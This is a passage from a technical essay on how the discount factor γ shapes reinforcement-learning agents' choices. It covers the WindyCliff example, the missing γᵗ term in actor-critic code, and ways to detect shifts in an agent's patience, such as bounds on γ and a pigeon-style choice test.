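*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2026) gives a clear case where γ changes the best route. Its WindyCliff task uses a grid 300 squares wide and 150 high, with the start and goal 20 squares apart on the bottom row and a cliff between them. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. It loses 100 for stepping onto the cliff and is sent back to the start. After each action, there is a 0.5 per cent chance that wind pushes the agent down three squares.

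Zhou and colleagues calculated the best route at several discount factors. The route became shorter and riskier as γ rose, and at low values of γ it made a long detour away from the cliff. An impatient agent takes the detour because the cliff is close and the goal is far away. From 28 steps away, the goal is worth about 7.5 points at γ = 0.99 and less than a ten-millionth of a point at γ = 0.5. On any square where one gust could blow the agent over the cliff, the expected loss is 0.5 points at either discount factor. At γ = 0.5 the agent loses almost nothing by arriving later, so it stays well clear of the edge.

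Even at γ = 0.99, the agent keeps away from the cliff edge. Its learned route takes 28 steps, the length of a path that climbs four rows, crosses 20 columns and comes down again. Four rows is the lowest height from which a single gust cannot push the agent into the cliff. So changing γ changed how much risk the agent took, which someone looking only for signs of impatience might have missed.

WindyCliff supports the premise that the discount used in training shapes an agent's choices, but it does not show drift, because γ stayed fixed throughout each run. The agents also used tables instead of neural networks. Changing γ hardly affected how fast they learned, so there was little reason to lower it.

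### What actor-critic code optimises

Many agents do not follow their training discount exactly, even when it never changes. To maximise the discounted return from the start of an episode, an actor should follow the average of

Σ γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ).

Here Q discounts the rewards that follow each action. The factor γᵗ discounts the decision itself, because a choice made t steps into the episode can affect only rewards at least t steps from the start. Common implementations keep the discount inside Q but leave out γᵗ. At γ = 0.99, a decision 1,000 steps into the episode should have a weight of about 0.00004, but these implementations give it a weight of 1.

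Nota and Thomas examined eight algorithms from a popular code library, including PPO, SAC and TD3. All eight omit the factor, but only one of the papers introducing them mentions this. According to *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022), researchers have often mistaken the shortened formula for the gradient of the discounted return.

Nota and Thomas prove that it need not be the gradient of anything. In their example, an agent moves on from the first state with probability p₁ and then collects a reward of 1 with probability p₂. Each probability depends on its own weight, and p₁′ and p₂′ are the derivatives. The shortened update changes the two weights in proportion to

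γp₁′p₂ and p₁p₂′.

If these were the slopes of a single function, differentiating the first by the second weight would give the same result as differentiating the second by the first weight. The two derivatives are γp₁′p₂′ and p₁′p₂′, which are equal only at γ = 1. So at any lower γ, the agent is not following the gradient of any objective, discounted or otherwise.

The shortened update can even lead to the worst possible policy. In another example, γ is 0 and a single weight sets the probability of choosing action A instead of B in every state. In the first state, A earns 1 point and B loses 1. In the second, A loses 2 and later earns 100, while B earns 2 and later loses 100. Always choosing A earns 99 points in total and gives the better first reward, so patient and myopic designers would both prefer it. But with γ = 0 the update uses only immediate rewards and counts both states equally.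 B's immediate advantage in the second state is twice A's in the first, so the agent learns to choose B everywhere and ends up with −99 points. With the missing factor restored, only the first state would count and the agent would learn to choose A.

This outcome depends on the two states sharing a weight. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard conditions, the shortened update still reaches the best discounted return if every state and action has its own weight. The shortened update can be faster or slower than the correct one, depending on the task. The guarantee assumes exact average updates and does not cover neural networks, which share weights across states.

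The proof by Nota and Thomas covers only the plain update summed over whole episodes. It does not cover PPO, which optimises a surrogate objective on fixed batches of data, or SAC, which learns from replayed experience.

Leaving out the factor often helps in practice. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* suggests that training on later states teaches the network better features. To test this, the researchers reversed the sign of the rewards after a certain time step, making later experience unlike earlier experience. The correct update, which keeps the factor, then did better. But it would nearly ignore most of a long game, so designers who care about the score of a whole game have another reason to leave the factor out.

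This mismatch also exists at a fixed γ, so it isn't drift, but its size depends on γ. In the two-weight example, the mismatch between the derivatives is proportional to 1−γ, so it is ten times as large at 0.9 as at 0.99. Wang, Zhou and colleagues find that the mismatch shrinks at least in proportion to 1−γ as γ approaches 1. A program that lowers γ therefore shortens the horizon and weakens the link between the discount and the policy.

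### Whether anyone would notice

A learned γ is a single number that the program can log at every update, so drift should be easy to detect in agents that learn γ. An engineer who sees it fall from 0.99 to 0.9 can stop the run.

Logged values of γ are easy to misread because small changes near 1 alter the horizon a great deal. Plotting 1/(1−γ) is better, but it still does not show whether γ has crossed one of the task's thresholds.

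Agents that learn a discount for each state are harder to interpret because the average discount may not reflect the states that matter. Suppose γ is 0.9 in a tenth of the states and 0.99 in the rest, for an average of 0.981. A reward at the end of a 100-step corridor keeps 37 per cent of its weight if the corridor runs through high-γ states, but less than 0.003 per cent if it runs through low-γ states. A gate that mixes ten critics is even harder to interpret because it has ten weights in each state.

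Some changes in patience do not show up in γ. For example, population-based training made Krueger and colleagues' learners cooperate with a discount factor of 0. Designers may also see a change and leave it alone because the score they report went up.

### Bounds and a fixed criterion

The simplest safeguard is to restrict the range of γ, as AdaGamma does. A bound limits how short the horizon can become, but the agent's choices can still change if the permitted range contains a threshold. A range of 0.9 to 0.999, for example, includes the threshold of 0.9923 for the choice between rewards of 1 and 2.

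Theory is little help in choosing a safe range for γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive a value of γ guaranteed to exceed the Blackwell threshold, using only the number of states and the size of the rewards and probabilities. For three states with predictable transitions and whole-number rewards of at most 2, their formula requires 1−γ to be about 10⁻¹⁸. Allamigeon and colleagues later tightened such bounds, but the hard examples they cite show that no usable guarantee can cover every large problem. Learning also becomes unstable long before γ gets that close to 1.

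An engineer could instead train agents at both ends of the range and check that they behave alike. This would catch many problems but not all, since the agent that faced a reward of 6 followed by a loss of 8 chose the same option at 0.2 and 0.9 but a different one at 0.4. Testing agents at several values in between would make the check more reliable but require more training runs.

Another safeguard is to fix the outer criterion before training and write down why it represents what the designers want. The record should include γ′, the length of play used for each evaluation, and any later step in which people or programs choose between finished agents, since that choice also selects for time preference. This record makes a poor criterion easier to spot, but it does not improve the criterion or correct a biased estimate of it.

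Engineers can sometimes speed up learning without changing the discount. In WindyCliff, Zhou and colleagues sent the agent back to the start at random moments during training. At moderate rates, this sped up learning and left the best policy unchanged. With a deep Q-network on Mountain Car, it helped only when rewards were rare and the goal was hard to find.

### A choice test

The most direct check is to give the trained agent a choice between sooner and later rewards. Psychologists have long done this with animals, and Fedus and colleagues cite measurements by one of these psychologists, James Mazur. In Mazur's adjusting-delay procedure, a pigeon chooses between a small reward after a fixed delay and a larger one after a delay that changes. The experimenter lengthens the changing delay when the bird picks the larger reward and shortens it when the bird picks the smaller one, until the bird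 chooses both about equally often.

Suppose an agent is indifferent between a reward A after a steps and a larger reward B after b steps. If it discounts with a single γ, then Aγᵃ = Bγᵇ, so

γ = (A/B)^(1/(b−a)).

For example, if the smaller reward of 1 is 10 steps away and the agent becomes indifferent when the larger reward of 2 is 79 steps away, then γ = 0.5^(1/69) = 0.990. An indifference point at 148 steps would imply γ = 0.995. When B is twice A, the effective horizon is about 1.44 times the gap b − a, so a 5 per cent error in the gap causes only about a 5 per cent error in the horizon.

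One indifference point is not enough to characterize an agent that mixes discount factors. The next table gives the calculated delay at which each of three agents would be indifferent between a reward of 1 and a reward of 2, with the γ implied by that delay in brackets.

| Delay to the reward of 1 | Fixed γ = 0.99 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.01 | Equal average of γ = 0.9 and 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 69 (0.990) | 100 (0.993) | 33 (0.979) |
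| 10 steps | 79 (0.990) | 120 (0.994) | 401 (0.998) |
| 100 steps | 169 (0.990) | 300 (0.997) | 793 (0.999) |

With a fixed γ, the gap between the two delays is always 69 steps. With the other two agents, the gap grows as the smaller reward moves further away, which is the property that leads to preference reversals. An experimenter who tested the averaging agent only with an immediate reward would estimate its horizon at about 48 steps, while a test with a 100-step delay would give an estimate of about 1,000.

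The test is harder to run on a deep agent than on a pigeon. The agent has to learn what each option leads to, and training it further for that purpose may change the preference under study. It would be safer to let the agent learn the options during its original training, with the current delay visible on the screen. Mazur's procedure also includes forced trials, in which only one option is available, so that the animal experiences both. In a deep agent, forced trials help to distinguish impatience from a failure to explore, but not from a value estimate that is too low.

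An agent that always takes the action it values most will switch abruptly from one option to the other at the indifference point instead of choosing each half the time, so the experimenter should look for the delay at which it switches. Each trial should end the episode, or an agent might take the smaller reward just to start the next trial sooner.

To attribute the result to adaptation, the experimenter also needs a control agent with the same network and experience but a fixed γ. If the control becomes indifferent at 79 steps and the adaptive agent at 33, adaptation has shortened the horizon from 100 steps to about 34, and only that difference between the agents is drift. The result applies only to the situations tested, because an agent whose discount varies from state to state may choose differently elsewhere.
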